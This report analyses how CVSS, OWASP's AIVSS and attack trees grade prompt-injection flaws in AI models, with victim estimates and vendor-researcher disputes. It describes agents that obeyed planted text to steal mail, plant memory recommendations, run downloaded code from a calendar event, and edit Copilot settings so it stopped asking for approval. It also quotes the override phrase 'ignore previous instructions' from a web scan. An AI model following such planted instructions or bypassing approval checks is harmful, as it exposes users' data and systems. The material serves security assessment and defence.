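Suppose an attack claims a steady number of victims each day until a patch appears, and half of the users who still have the flaw then install the patch each week. This delay in updating adds the equivalent of about ten more days of full exposure (7 days divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If the developer needs two days to write the fix, the total is about 12 days for installed software and two for a hosted service.

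Hosting therefore increases how many people an attack can reach on the first day, but it can also greatly shorten the attack. Which effect matters more depends on how soon the developer learns of the flaw. A researcher who reports the flaw privately gives the developer time to fix it before most attackers know about it. If attackers find it first, all of the service's users are exposed until someone notices.

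The developer is well placed to notice attacks, since the sessions run on its servers and it can search its logs for earlier use of the same trick. Customers can see much less. They usually can't test the repair on a copy of the service, and a later change to the model could reopen the flaw for all of them even if they change nothing.

Public records can add to the confusion. OpenCVE's page on EchoLeak states that no vendor fix or workaround is available, while Microsoft's vector string on the same page includes "RL:O", the code for an official fix. The vector is right, but a customer who read only the text would think the flaw was still open. A customer who used CISA's tree and got "Attend" for EchoLeak would have had nothing to install, and could only have checked its own records for signs of theft or asked Microsoft to do so.

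### Planted text on the public web

If attackers were running campaigns like the browser attack, some of their pages should be publicly visible. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After a review of the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

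Very few of the injections resemble the browser attack. Including examples from two services that scan internet-connected machines, there were 15,387 injections, of which 13 were aimed at data theft. Nine of these were attempts to make an assistant reveal its hidden instructions, and four were requests for secrets. The largest group were instructions to AI systems to produce nonsense. Others prohibited AI systems from reusing the page's content or tested whether a visitor was a bot. Site owners had placed about 80% of the Common Crawl injections themselves, so the typical author was annoyed by automated visitors rather than trying to steal data.

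These counts suggest that users would rarely meet a dangerous page by chance. The 13 theft attempts were on ten pages. Even if all ten were in Common Crawl, a million people who each summarised one random page a day would together meet about three theft attempts a year. If 5% of attempts succeeded, the expected number of victims would be about 0.15 a year. Users also visit popular sites more often than obscure ones, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the most popular sites. So the danger in the browser attack comes almost entirely from the attacker's ability to bring people to his page.

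Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 of them, gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models with unpublished weights, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed the planted text in 0.6% of runs, and small open models did so in 4.2%. Across all models, injections worked most often in plain text, at 3.9%, probably because removing a page's code also removes the signs that some of its text was hidden.

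At 0.6%, the browser attack would have about two expected victims instead of 15. But that rate is an average over injections that strangers left on the web, many of them crude, and the tested models had no tools or mailboxes. It is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed after a researcher had refined it against one product.

Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after searching Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests for AI systems to stay away and a small number of attempts at data theft, one of which was a site owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The number of injections it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

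Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss an injection written like an ordinary sentence, as EchoLeak's was. Common Crawl omits most social media and everything behind a login. An attacker can also show the planted text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Neither search covered email, which carries the attacks with the largest estimates.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases from live websites in March 2026. One was hidden text meant to make an agent send $5,000 to a payment account. Unit 42 also described a scam advertisement, which it had first reported in December 2025, with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this trick working against a deployed system.

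Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders can rarely see whether an injection succeeded. It rates all attempts to destroy data as critical, and these made up 14.2% of its detections. One was a hidden comment instructing AI systems to delete their databases. Google found similar commands and thought the one it examined was unlikely to succeed. Unit 42's "critical" rating therefore describes the harm if the attack fully succeeded, and isn't evidence that many people are in danger.

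### A button that supplies the command

The clearest evidence of widespread use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

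All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate these buttons, so a company needs almost no skill to add one. The possible harm is less obvious than theft. An assistant that has stored such an instruction might favour one firm's financial or medical advice months later, when the user has forgotten the button.

These buttons combine the lure and the trigger command. In the browser attack, 70% of visitors are unaffected because they never ask for a summary. Everyone who clicks a button supplies the command, so the same figures would give 50 expected victims instead of 15. The share of people who click may also be higher than 0.1%, because the button offers something readers want. The planted instruction arrives as part of the user's own request, so a defence that looks for instructions in outside text would not mark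 it.

Microsoft counted attempts only in the email traffic it examined, and didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot after adding protections. The count is enough to show that outsiders use this method on ordinary people, but not to fill in the last two figures of an estimate.

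### What few recorded incidents can show

OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks draws on 6,639 incidents and ranks prompt injection first despite its low incident count. Misinformation was among the leading risks by number of incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Part of the difference in counts may be that people can see a false answer, whereas a successful injection can leave the victim with an ordinary summary and no reason to report anything. If the victim discovers the loss, whoever records it may classify it as a disclosure of sensitive information without knowing that an injection caused it.

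Incidents also vary in size. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records Microsoft's entire finding as one event, although it covers 50 prompts and an unknown number of clicks. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the attacks to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft counted 31, so the details in such records may need checking.

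A lack of reports is weaker evidence that an attack hasn't happened if the attack would have few victims or if victims rarely notice. Suppose one victim in a thousand discovers the theft, traces it to the assistant and reports it. An emailed attack with 5,000 victims would have a 99% chance of producing at least one report, while the browser attack, with 15 victims, would have a 1.5% chance. If only one victim in 100,000 reported it, even the emailed attack would produce no reports 95% of the time.

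A low count is therefore reasonable evidence against large, careless campaigns, whose victims would probably have noticed by now, but weak evidence against small or well-hidden ones. The count also comes from a period when attackers had easier ways to steal mail and fewer assistants could send it. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work.

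For a newly reported flaw, the general record matters less than what happens after publication. A customer that lowers its CVSS 4.0 score because nobody has reported an attack has to watch for reports and raise the score if one appears. If the flaw is in a hosted assistant, the customer may have to rely on the developer to disclose what it found in its logs.

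## Do scoring systems made for AI grade these attacks better?

Several groups have proposed scoring systems for AI because they think CVSS leaves out much of what makes an AI flaw dangerous. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a CVSS 4.0 base score according to how much the AI system can do by itself. It gives the browser attack a higher score than CVSS does, but it has no metric of its own for user interaction or success rate.

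### Where the criticism of CVSS came from

Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, scored 56 published attacks with CVSS and other established systems. The scores varied little between attacks, and they concluded that metrics with fixed values, such as those in CVSS, are poorly suited to these attacks. However, each score averaged the judgements of three language models, so some of the similarity may have come from the models used for grading.

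*SkillVetBench* (2026) similarly criticizes CVSS 4.0 for having no metric for how easily an attacker can hijack a prompt. The benchmark grades skills, which are add-ons that people install in AI agents. The mean CVSS score was 1.84 for skills that exposed data and 2.30 for those with supply-chain problems. Both scores are in the low band, but the benchmark's own method marked both groups as suspicious.

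The missing metric is a gap, but a grader who knows what an injection can steal can still record the theft under confidentiality. The browser attack exposes data, for example, and it scores 7.1 with passive interaction. The mean of 1.84 more likely reflects how little direct harm the grader saw in most of the skills than an inability of CVSS to express data theft.

### How OWASP's system works

The current version of OWASP AIVSS, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The security vendor Spektion still listed it as the latest version in mid-2026.

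A grader first works out the CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP doesn't allow version 3.1 scores, because the two versions' metrics aren't directly comparable. The grader then gives the AI system 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, adds them up and applies two formulas:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

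The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 unless the grader can show that defences work. The grader rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

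The table scores the browser assistant on the ten factors, assuming that it remembers only the current session and keeps partial logs.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Browser assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its tools | 1.0 |
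| Context | Uses many signals from its surroundings to decide what to do | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves very differently on identical inputs, with weak safeguards | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 |
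| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |
| Sum | | 5.0 |

With passive interaction and no other obstacle, the CVSS score is 7.1. A researcher has published the attack, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.41, and the AIVSS score is 8.5, which is high.

### Does user interaction change the result?

None of the ten factors records what the victim has to do, so user interaction affects the AIVSS score only through the CVSS score, and the second step weakens that effect.

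For any agent with a factor sum of 5.0 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, the formulas before mitigation simplify to 4.85 + 0.515 × the CVSS score. The gap between any two CVSS scores therefore shrinks by almost half.

| Version of the browser attack | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 8.7, high | 9.3, critical |
| Passive interaction | 7.1, high | 8.5, high |
| Active interaction | 6.9, medium | 8.4, high |
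| Passive interaction, attack requirements present | 6.0, medium | 7.9, high |
| Passive interaction, only mail that isn't sensitive | 5.3, medium | 7.6, high |

One advantage of this is that the severity band no longer depends on whether "summarise this page" counts as passive or active interaction, since the attack is rated high either way. Graders can still dispute whether an ordinary command counts as interaction at all, and if it doesn't, the attack becomes critical. EchoLeak's graders faced the same choice and didn't count the victim's question as interaction.

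The other differences in the table affect the severity band less than they should. An attack that can reach only harmless mail gets the same band as one that can reach all mail.

Graders can easily misread the interaction metric, as OWASP did in its own example of prompt injection. In that example, an attacker talks to an assistant over several sessions and gradually changes its goal until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP rates the interaction as active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". But the metric records whether someone *other* than the attacker has to take part, so the value should be none. That correction would raise the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6.

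### Does the success rate?

AIVSS has no metric for how often an attack works either. If the model obeys the planted text only one time in twenty, a grader can mark the CVSS metric "Attack Requirements" as present, which lowers the AIVSS score from 8.5 to 7.9. The score would be the same 7.9 if the attack worked one time in a thousand.

The non-determinism factor moves the score in the opposite direction, adding more points the more the agent's behaviour varies. A second browser assistant that is fully deterministic and obeys the attacker's page every time would get 0 for non-determinism, giving it a factor sum of 4.0 and a score of 8.2. The assistant that obeys one time in twenty would score higher, at 8.5, if the grader leaves attack requirements at none, even though the attack on it is less reliable.

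OWASP can defend the factor on other grounds. Developers find it harder to test an unpredictable agent, and a defence that holds in a hundred trials may fail in the next. It also recognises that some agent flaws take effect only under certain random conditions, and calls for assessors to move from "exploitability" to "probability". But the formulas contain no probability, so a grader still has to report the rate separately.

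### Ten examples, all high or critical

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten categories of agent risk. The prompt-injection example has the lowest CVSS score.

| Example | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Exploited orchestrating agent | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
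| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply-chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation by prompt injection | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

For the injection, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, more than twice the CVSS score it starts from. AIVSS puts the attack in the same severity band as the theft of a mailbox, even though the assistant in this example has no relevant tools and leaks very little. Microsoft's AI bug bar lists no severity level for an injection that only changes an assistant's output, and Chromium expects page content to influence what Chrome's assistant writes.

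The CVSS scores in the table cover all four severity bands, but under AIVSS, seven of the ten examples are critical and three are high. Bahar and Wazan used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, to show that older systems gave different attacks nearly the same scores. By that measure, the scores in OWASP's examples vary by 31% under CVSS and only 9% under AIVSS. OWASP picked these examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores for a random sample of flaws would vary more. But the formula also compresses the scores, most strongly for the most capable agents. If an agent got full points on every factor, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would score 9.7 under AIVSS.

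Only one pair switches order in OWASP's ten examples, although OWASP says that the uplift can considerably reshuffle the order in which a team should fix flaws. Cascading failures score 7.1 before the uplift, below identity impersonation at 7.4, and 9.4 after it, above identity impersonation at 9.3. Both final scores are critical, and OWASP tells readers to treat scores within a band as equivalent.

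Within a single product such as the browser assistant, AIVSS ranks flaws in the same order as CVSS if they all have the same factor sum and threat multiplier. The uplift is more useful to a company that runs several agents and wants to compare flaws across them.

### How it treats mitigations

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score:

| Strength | What the grader has to find | Factor | Browser attack | Highest possible score |
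|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | Defences are absent or ineffective | 1.00 | 8.5, high | 10.0 |
| Partial | Defences are incomplete, hard to enforce or not tested realistically | 0.83 | 7.1, high | 8.3 |
| Strong | Defences are tested and work consistently in real conditions | 0.67 | 5.7, medium | 6.7 |

A flaw behind strong defences can be rated medium at most, and one behind partial defences cannot be rated critical. The judgement of how strong the defences are can therefore outweigh everything else in the score. A developer has an incentive to call its injection filter a partial mitigation. But if the reported attack gets past the filter every time, the filter is ineffective against that attack and the factor should stay at 1.00.

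AIVSS also scores an attack too high when a defence stops it completely. If the browser can't send any data out, the CVSS score is 0, but AIVSS still adds an uplift of 10 × 0.5 × 0.97, giving 4.9, or medium. The factor for strong mitigation lowers this only to 3.2. OWASP's four-step procedure makes no exception for harmless flaws, so the grader has to use common sense to decide that there is nothing to score.

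OWASP chose the minimum of 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. The reasoning applies to probabilistic defences such as filters and training, but not to a fixed limit on what the agent can reach.

Graders can also count one defence several times. Suppose the browser starts asking "Send this email?" before each message. User interaction becomes active, which lowers the CVSS score by only 0.2 points, to 6.9. The assistant no longer acts without approval, so its autonomy falls from 1.0 to 0 and the AIVSS score falls to 8.1. If the grader also counts the confirmation request as a partial mitigation, the AIVSS score falls to 6.7, which is medium.

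### What changed from version 0.5

In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues used version 0.5 of AIVSS to grade 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. In that version, the grader averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. A threat to an agent with few agentic features could therefore score lower on AIVSS than on CVSS. In version 0.8, the factors can only raise the score.

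The factors also changed slightly between versions 0.5 and 0.8, with reliance on natural language replacing goal-driven planning.

The new formula makes a large difference to the score for one of the threats, an indirect prompt injection. In this attack, planted text in a product catalogue, for example, leads the shopping agent to prepare a payment the user didn't intend. Aviv and colleagues rated the user interaction as passive and gave the threat a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. With these inputs, version 0.5 gave a score of 7.2, while version 0.8 gives 9.4, which is critical.

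| Attack | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection of a shopping agent | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, high | 9.4, critical |
| Reuse of a payment authorisation by a single agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, medium | 9.3, critical |
| Browser attack, passive interaction | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5.9, medium | 8.5, high |

The change of formula moves the reused authorisation up two bands, although the attack is the same. Anyone who quotes an AIVSS score therefore needs to give the version, as with CVSS. OWASP also revised its risk categories for version 0.8 and took in more than 1,000 public comments, but the new formula affects the grade most.

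### Do different graders reach the same score?

Aviv and colleagues tested this for version 0.5. They selected 25 of their threats and recruited eight people from academia and industry to grade them. Every participant graded the same five threats and one of two batches of ten, for a total of 120 ratings. Participants chose values for the 11 CVSS base metrics and the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the severity bands from those values.

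Pairs of graders chose the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the band the researchers' own grader had assigned. Agreement was also high on two statistics that correct for chance, Gwet's AC2 (0.984) and Krippendorff's alpha (0.802), where 1 is perfect agreement. Both statistics gave partial credit when graders were only one band apart. The 95% confidence interval for alpha was wide, from 0.520 to 0.978.

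The percentages are encouraging, but they are limited evidence for AIVSS. The participants had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire told them how the payment system was set up in each case. A triager who receives a short bug report has to work that out alone. Two graders can also disagree about several factors and still choose the same band, particularly in a version that averages everything. The study measured consistency, so eight people who shared a mistaken idea of what makes an agent dangerous would have agreed just as often.

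The result doesn't necessarily hold for version 0.8. In the browser example, another grader could reasonably rate tools, context, opacity and persistence at 1.0 instead of 0.5. Access to a whole mailbox is arguably powerful, and few users could trace why the assistant sent a message. Those ratings would raise the factor sum to 7.0 and the score to 9.1, which would make the attack critical instead of high.

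The participants didn't judge mitigations, because the researchers set that factor to 1.0 throughout. Other evidence suggests that people find this judgement harder. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares two assessors who rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their ratings matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. They disagreed mostly about controls that the documentation described but no inspectable evidence confirmed. A developer's claim that its assistant "filters malicious instructions" is often in this category. In AIVSS, a difference of one level can lower the browser attack's score from 7.1 to 5.7.

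### Should an agent's autonomy raise the score?

OWASP argues for the uplift by comparing two systems with the same SQL injection flaw, which has a CVSS score of 8.0. It considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

CVSS can already record much of this difference. If the agent can send out data that the reporting tool can't, a grader should rate the confidentiality impact higher. Version 4.0 also has three metrics for harm that spreads to other systems. OWASP tells graders to rate those metrics by everything the agent can reach through its tools and its connections to other agents. The grader then counts the same reach again under the tools and multi-agent factors.

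The uplift is easier to justify when the harm is uncertain. FIRST tells CVSS graders to count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve. A researcher may have shown that planted text can make an agent read one file, but not what else an attacker could make it do. If the agent has many tools and needs no human approval, the attacker has more to try, and the CVSS score doesn't reflect that. In the browser attack, however, the researcher has already demonstrated the theft of the mail, and the extra 1.4 points stand for further harm that nobody has shown.

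The factors are also useful as a checklist. If a flaw has a low CVSS score and a large uplift, OWASP advises developers to focus on restricting the agent rather than on the flaw, for example by removing tools, shortening its memory or requiring more approvals. David C gives similar advice for prompt injection, since attackers can always find another wording. Developers can follow this advice using the ten ratings, without combining them into a score.

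The decimal places suggest more precision than these ratings can support. OWASP describes the scores as ordinal, meaning they rank flaws, but the gap between 5 and 6 needn't equal the gap between 9 and 10, so it warns against averaging them. But the formula adds and multiplies ratings that are at best ordinal too. It also gives all ten factors equal weight, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as the ability to act without approval. That seems wrong for an attack that steals mail in a single step.

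OWASP offers no evidence that flaws with higher AIVSS scores cause more harm or attract more attackers. CVSS has a similar weakness, since its weights also came from expert judgement. Experts may be poor guides to which AI attacks will be common. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of LLM risks with a ranking by recorded incidents. Prompt injection fell from first in the experts' ranking to twelfth in the incident ranking, although the incident records probably miss many injections. Over the 17 risks the analysis could measure, agreement between the rankings was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because that interval includes 0, the two rankings may agree only by chance.

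Established scoring systems often disagree even about ordinary software flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorts the results of CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's Exploitability Index into levels and finds almost no agreement beyond chance. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because EPSS predicts attacks while CVSS grades the flaw. A team that adds AIVSS to these systems needs to know what it measures. Its score combines the severity of the flaw, the abilities of the agent, the state of known exploits and the strength of defences, so a reader who sees only "8.5" can't tell how much each factor contributed.

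### Keeping severity and likelihood apart

A draft framework for jailbreaks avoids some of this mixing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released it for comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Graders score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four properties. Severity depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of task it works for. Likelihood depends on how easy it is to find and to use. The combined rating runs from low to critical, but readers can still see severity and likelihood separately.

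The Forum designed this framework to grade cases where people misuse a model themselves, so it doesn't account for a victim who follows a link or asks for a summary. The browser attack would probably get 0 for added capability, because it gives the attacker someone's mail, not a more capable model. When that property gets a 0, graders use ordinary security ratings instead. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

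Attack trees can represent the victim's role much better. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into the steps or routes that lead to it. The attacker must complete every step under an "and" branch but only one route under an "or" branch. Researchers applied attack trees to an LLM-based medical assistant in 2026.

For the browser assistant, the goal is to obtain a user's mail, and the tree might have two routes:

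- **A public page:** the user follows the lure, *and* asks for a summary, *and* the model obeys.
- **A planted email:** the user asks a question that retrieves the email, *and* the model obeys.

If the analyst has a probability for each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, she can multiply them to get the probability that the whole route succeeds. The invented figures from the earlier victim estimate give 0.1% × 30% × 5%, or 0.0015%, for the page and 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, for the email. An attacker who tried both routes on a million people could expect about 5,015 victims.

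The tree also shows how many of those victims each defence would save. A warning that halved the number of people who follow links would save about seven. Training that halved the model's compliance would save about 2,500, because both routes depend on the model complying. A complete block on sending data out would save them all. Neither CVSS nor AIVSS can show this, since each produces one score for the whole attack.

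An attack tree measures risk more than severity, and the analyst still has to judge separately how bad it would be to lose the mail. It also takes much longer than a CVSS score and depends on probabilities that few developers have measured. Its most serious weakness is that it covers only the routes the analyst has thought of. An analyst who drew a tree for Copilot before EchoLeak could easily have left out the Teams service that the attack used.

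## Why do vendors and researchers grade the same flaw differently?

Vendors and researchers often agree about what a prompt injection did but disagree about how much of it is the vendor's fault. In two well-documented disputes, the vendor responded to a high grade by declining to treat the report as a flaw it should fix, rather than by assigning a lower grade.

### A calendar event that runs code

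LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026, concerns extensions that connect Anthropic's Claude to other services and programs. LayerX, a browser-security company, created a Google Calendar event called "Task Management" containing instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude passed the instructions to an extension that can execute commands, and the code ran with the user's full privileges.

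LayerX scored the flaw 10 out of 10 and stated that it needs no user interaction, but published no vector. Both versions of CVSS require "none" for user interaction to reach a 10, so LayerX can't have counted the user's request as interaction. Version 3.1 also requires changed scope, meaning that the attack crosses from one security authority to another. That is doubtful here, because LayerX complains that the extensions run without a sandbox (a restricted area that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer), so a grader could reasonably say that the attack crossed no such boundary.

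| Version 3.1 values, with low complexity and high impact throughout | Changed scope | Unchanged scope |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Interaction required | 9.6 | 8.8 |

Even the lowest of these scores is high, so the disagreement over the score matters less than Anthropic's decision not to fix the flaw. Anthropic didn't dispute the facts, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). AI CERTs, a certification provider, reports that Anthropic argued the extensions resemble local developer tools and fall outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against.

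The disagreement is therefore over who is responsible for a combination of tools that the user installed. A calendar connector and a command runner can each work as intended, and the danger arises when Claude passes text from one to the other. LayerX thinks Claude should never do this without asking the user at least once.

### Hidden characters in an invitation

Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested "ASCII smuggling", which hides text in characters that people can't see but a model can read. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which he wrote as vict0ni, describes an invitation that appeared in the calendar as "Meeting" but that Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." He could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser's details. The victim didn't need to accept the invitation.

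FireTail reported the Gemini flaw to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's explanation that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that a person still has to be fooled. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports the reply from FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, that removing social-engineering risks does make users safer.

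Markopoulos gives no numerical score in his account. The score would depend on which consequence a grader counted, as these CVSS 3.1 figures show. They assume a low-complexity network attack that requires user interaction and has unchanged scope.

| What the grader counts | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini repeats false details from the attacker's own invitation | None | 0 |
| The attacker alters what Gemini tells the user about her calendar | Low integrity | 4.3 |
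| Hidden text in an email makes Gemini send out sensitive information | High confidentiality | 6.5 |

Google's answer fits the first row. FireTail warned that the technique could turn phishing into an "autonomous data extraction tool," which fits the third row. But the attack Markopoulos describes in detail changes only what Gemini reports, so it supports the second row at most.

FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. This is good evidence that Google could have fixed the problem, though a flaw that is easy to fix isn't necessarily severe.

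### One attack on three vendors

In another case, contrary to the usual pattern, a vendor itself gave the flaw a near-maximum score. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes "Comment and Control", an attack in which text planted in GitHub comments could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The security engineer Aonan Guan discovered it with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

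Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4, and paid Guan $100, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Google paid him $1,337 and GitHub $500. The article calls Anthropic's payment notably low for that score and notes that the company's bounty programme treats findings about agent tools separately from those about model safety. The payments may also differ because the attack did more harm in one product than in another.

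The disagreement in this case was about what should happen after a flaw is graded. All three companies fixed their products, but none had issued a CVE identifier or a GitHub security advisory by the time the article appeared. Customers get no warning from a critical grade if only the finder and the vendor know about it.

### A dispute that was probably a mistake

GitHub Copilot's CVE-2025-53773 appears to have two very different severity scores. An attacker could plant text in source code or a GitHub issue that made the coding assistant edit a settings file so that it no longer asked for approval, and then run the attacker's commands. Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues (2025) give a score of 9.6 in the abstract of *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems*. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025),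 lists Microsoft's score of 7.8.

Later in the review, Gulyamov and colleagues give the 9.6 as the score for CamoLeak, a different Copilot flaw that leaked code and secrets from private repositories. They offer no argument against Microsoft's vector, so they most likely confused the two flaws in the abstract. A reader couldn't spot the mistake from the number alone, because changing Microsoft's attack vector from local to network and its scope from unchanged to changed would give CVE-2025-53773 a score of exactly 9.6.

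Descriptions of this flaw vary in smaller ways too. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* calls it "critical" in the same paragraph that quotes Microsoft's score of 7.8, which falls in the "high" range. Two databases list vectors under CVSS version 2, an older version that has no separate metric for user interaction. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists low complexity and a score of 7.2, while Rapid7's *Microsoft Visual Studio* (2025) lists medium complexity, which works out at 6.9. Neither explains the choice, but whoever chose "medium" may have been counting the user's part in the attack.

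### What the two sides count differently

Vendors and researchers often grade a flaw differently because they disagree about what counts as part of the product. Anthropic can say that its product is Claude and that a command runner is a separate tool with powers the user wanted. LayerX can answer that Anthropic's marketplace distributes the extensions, that installing one takes a single click, and that Claude selects which ones to combine. LayerX's argument is stronger for this attack because the unsafe decision happens inside Claude. It would be weaker if a bug in an extension let an attacker in without involving Claude.

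A vendor may also argue that the user agreed to the risk. In LayerX's example, the user installed the extensions and gave Claude a broad request. If she had written the calendar event herself, she might have wanted Claude to run the code. But Claude mistakenly treated a stranger's text as hers, and she didn't consent to that by asking for help with her calendar. The consent argument is even weaker in FireTail's case because the victim couldn't see the hidden text. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes Google's position as leaving responsibility with the end user, but a user can do little about characters that her calendar doesn't display.

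Researchers tend to describe the worst case they can demonstrate, while vendors know more about how people typically use the product. LayerX's worst case needs a user who has both kinds of extension and delegates a task in vague terms. LayerX counts more than 10,000 active users as affected but doesn't state how many have both. A risk estimate depends heavily on that number, but a base score doesn't, so a vendor who cites typical use to lower a severity grade is confusing severity with risk.

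Vendors and researchers can also grade different portions of the same attack chain. In the Copilot flaw, one step is editing a settings file, and the chain ends with the attacker running code. A grader who counted only the edit, as a low integrity impact, and kept Microsoft's other values would get a score of 3.3. Microsoft scored the whole chain at 7.8, and was right to do so because the researcher had shown that the first step led to the last. In its reply to FireTail, Google counted only Gemini's display of false information, whereas FireTail also counted the fraud that might follow.

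### Graders with nothing at stake

Graders can disagree even without self-interest. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to grade ordinary software flaws under version 3.1. Each received four of eight short descriptions and had no stake in the result.

Graders disagreed most about scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined scope, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Graders also disagreed about whether an attack required user interaction. 76% marked it as required when the victim had to click a malicious link, but only 58% did when the malicious code was already on a site and ran as soon as the victim visited. FIRST's published examples call for "required" in both cases.

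The second result is a useful comparison for the browser attack, where the text is also planted on a page beforehand. Two of these graders chosen at random would disagree about interaction 49% of the time and about scope 48% of the time. If their judgments of interaction and scope are independent, only about 27% of pairs would agree on both.

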